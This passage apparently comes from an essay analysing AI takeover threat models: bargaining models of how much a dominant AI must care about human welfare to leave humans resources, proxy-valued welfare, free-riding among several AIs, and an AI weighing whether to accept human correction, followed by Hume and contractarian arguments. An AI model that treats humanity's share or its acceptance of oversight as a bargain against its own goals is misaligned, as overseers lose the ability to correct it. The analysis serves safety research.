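Restoring the pre-AI baseline would usually take more care than keeping people alive. Here α is again the weight that Mohseni's AI gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal, and κ is the output it gets for that goal from all the resources together. Suppose the AI needs nothing from humans and fighting costs it nothing. Leaving humans the share x that restores their baseline b then costs its goal κx and adds b to human welfare. The AI is better off doing this than keeping everything only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx. This gives the lower bound

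α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

With b = 0.632, the bound takes these values:

| AI's capability (κ) | Share that restores the baseline (x) | Lower bound on α |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 |

The bound holds however the two sides bargain, but meeting it may not be enough. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will stop giving resources once the next unit is worth more to its own goal than to human welfare. With κ = 10 and x = 0.1, it will restore the baseline only if α is above about 0.73.

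Mohseni points out that α depends on the model's units for the two payoffs. The bound of 0.61 in the first row therefore does not mean that an AI has to care 61 percent as much as a loving parent would. If human welfare counted for a thousand times as many units, that bound would fall to about 0.0016 without any change in the AI's behaviour. The direction in which the bound moves does not depend on the units. When κ rises and x stays the same, the bound approaches 1. When x falls as fast as κ rises, the bound doesn't move.

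Whether x would fall that fast depends on how the AI grows. If it acquires more resources while humans need the same amount, κ rises, x falls and the bound does not change. If the AI learns to get more from each unit of land and energy while human needs stay the same, κ rises and x does not change. Mohseni thinks technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more.

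An AI with a limited goal would be much easier to satisfy. If nine tenths of the stake gave it everything it wanted, it would lose nothing by leaving humans the rest. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. He argues that developers want systems that persist with hard problems, so they would replace an AI that stopped early, and that an AI with a limited goal might build a successor without one.

The dispute about slight care also depends on whether the AI's care grows with its wealth. Suppose an AI would give up ten Earths to keep humans alive, but no more. It would leave them one planet. But if keeping them alive also delayed its expansion and lost it a billionth of the stake, it would lose 1,000 Earths when S is a trillion, and it would refuse. An AI willing to give up a millionth of whatever it had would give up as much as a million Earths. Christiano's comparisons with human spending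 are most reassuring if an AI's concern for humans is proportional like this. If its concern is fixed, a larger stake makes humans less safe.

The AI might also learn in training to value a measurable proxy for human welfare that tracks it only partly. Mohseni gives this proxy a fidelity ψ, from 0 to 1, and shows that the AI bargains as if its alignment were αψ/(1 − α + αψ). An AI with α = 0.9 and ψ = 0.1 would treat humans no better than one with α = 0.47 that cared about their welfare directly.

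Having several caring AIs wouldn't necessarily help. When one gives resources to humans, it also satisfies the others that care, so each would rather leave the giving to another AI. Mohseni shows that an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. If AIs also grow in proportion to what they keep, the generous ones shrink relative to the rest. A single AI that cares too little is then enough to eventually reduce the human share to the pre-AI baseline or below.

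Humans may also want things that a caring AI would be reluctant to give them, such as the power to correct it. Barnett's point that a small share of resources can satisfy humans applies best to people who want only goods and services. Mohseni also models people who value control as well as consumption. The AI they face has a limited goal and all the bargaining power. Suppose control makes up 30 percent of what humans value, no amount of consumption could make up for losing all of it, and the AI's goal is 90 percent satisfied. If humans with full control would correct the AI half of the time, α, which measures how much the AI cares about humans, has to be at least 0.6 for them to be as well off as before. If they would always correct it, α has to be at least 0.75. So the better human oversight works, the more an AI has to care about humans before it will accept that oversight.

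### Gentle treatment without justice

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined creatures that lived among humans and could reason, but were too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone suffer for mistreating them. He thought humans would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could own nothing without human permission.

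Hume's reason was that justice exists because it is useful to those who live under it. Rules of property let people of roughly equal strength live together without constant fighting. If one side could take whatever it liked without suffering for it, such rules would not benefit it. If p = 1 and both a and g were zero, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures, and only the AI's kindness would protect them.

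Hume assumed that the strong would have ordinary human sympathies, but an AI might have nothing similar. Even human sympathy is not very reliable. Hume observed that Europeans had been tempted to think of Native Americans as creatures of this kind, and had abandoned the restraints of both justice and humanity.

Contractarians, who derive justice from terms that self-interested parties would agree to, could reply that the strong do not know how long they will stay strong. An AI might one day meet a more powerful one, or build one. It would then want a rule that the strong leave the weak enough to live on. If it owned a trillion Earths, a one-in-a-million chance that the rule would save them all would be worth a million Earths to it, more than the 1,000 it might have to give up to spare humans.

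This reply gives the AI a selfish reason to spare people it doesn't need to fear. But the reason holds only if sparing them makes a stronger AI more likely to spare this one. The stronger AI might never find out what happened to humans, or might follow a rule that protects only weaker AIs. And an AI that was certain it would always be the strongest would not have this reason to spare humans.
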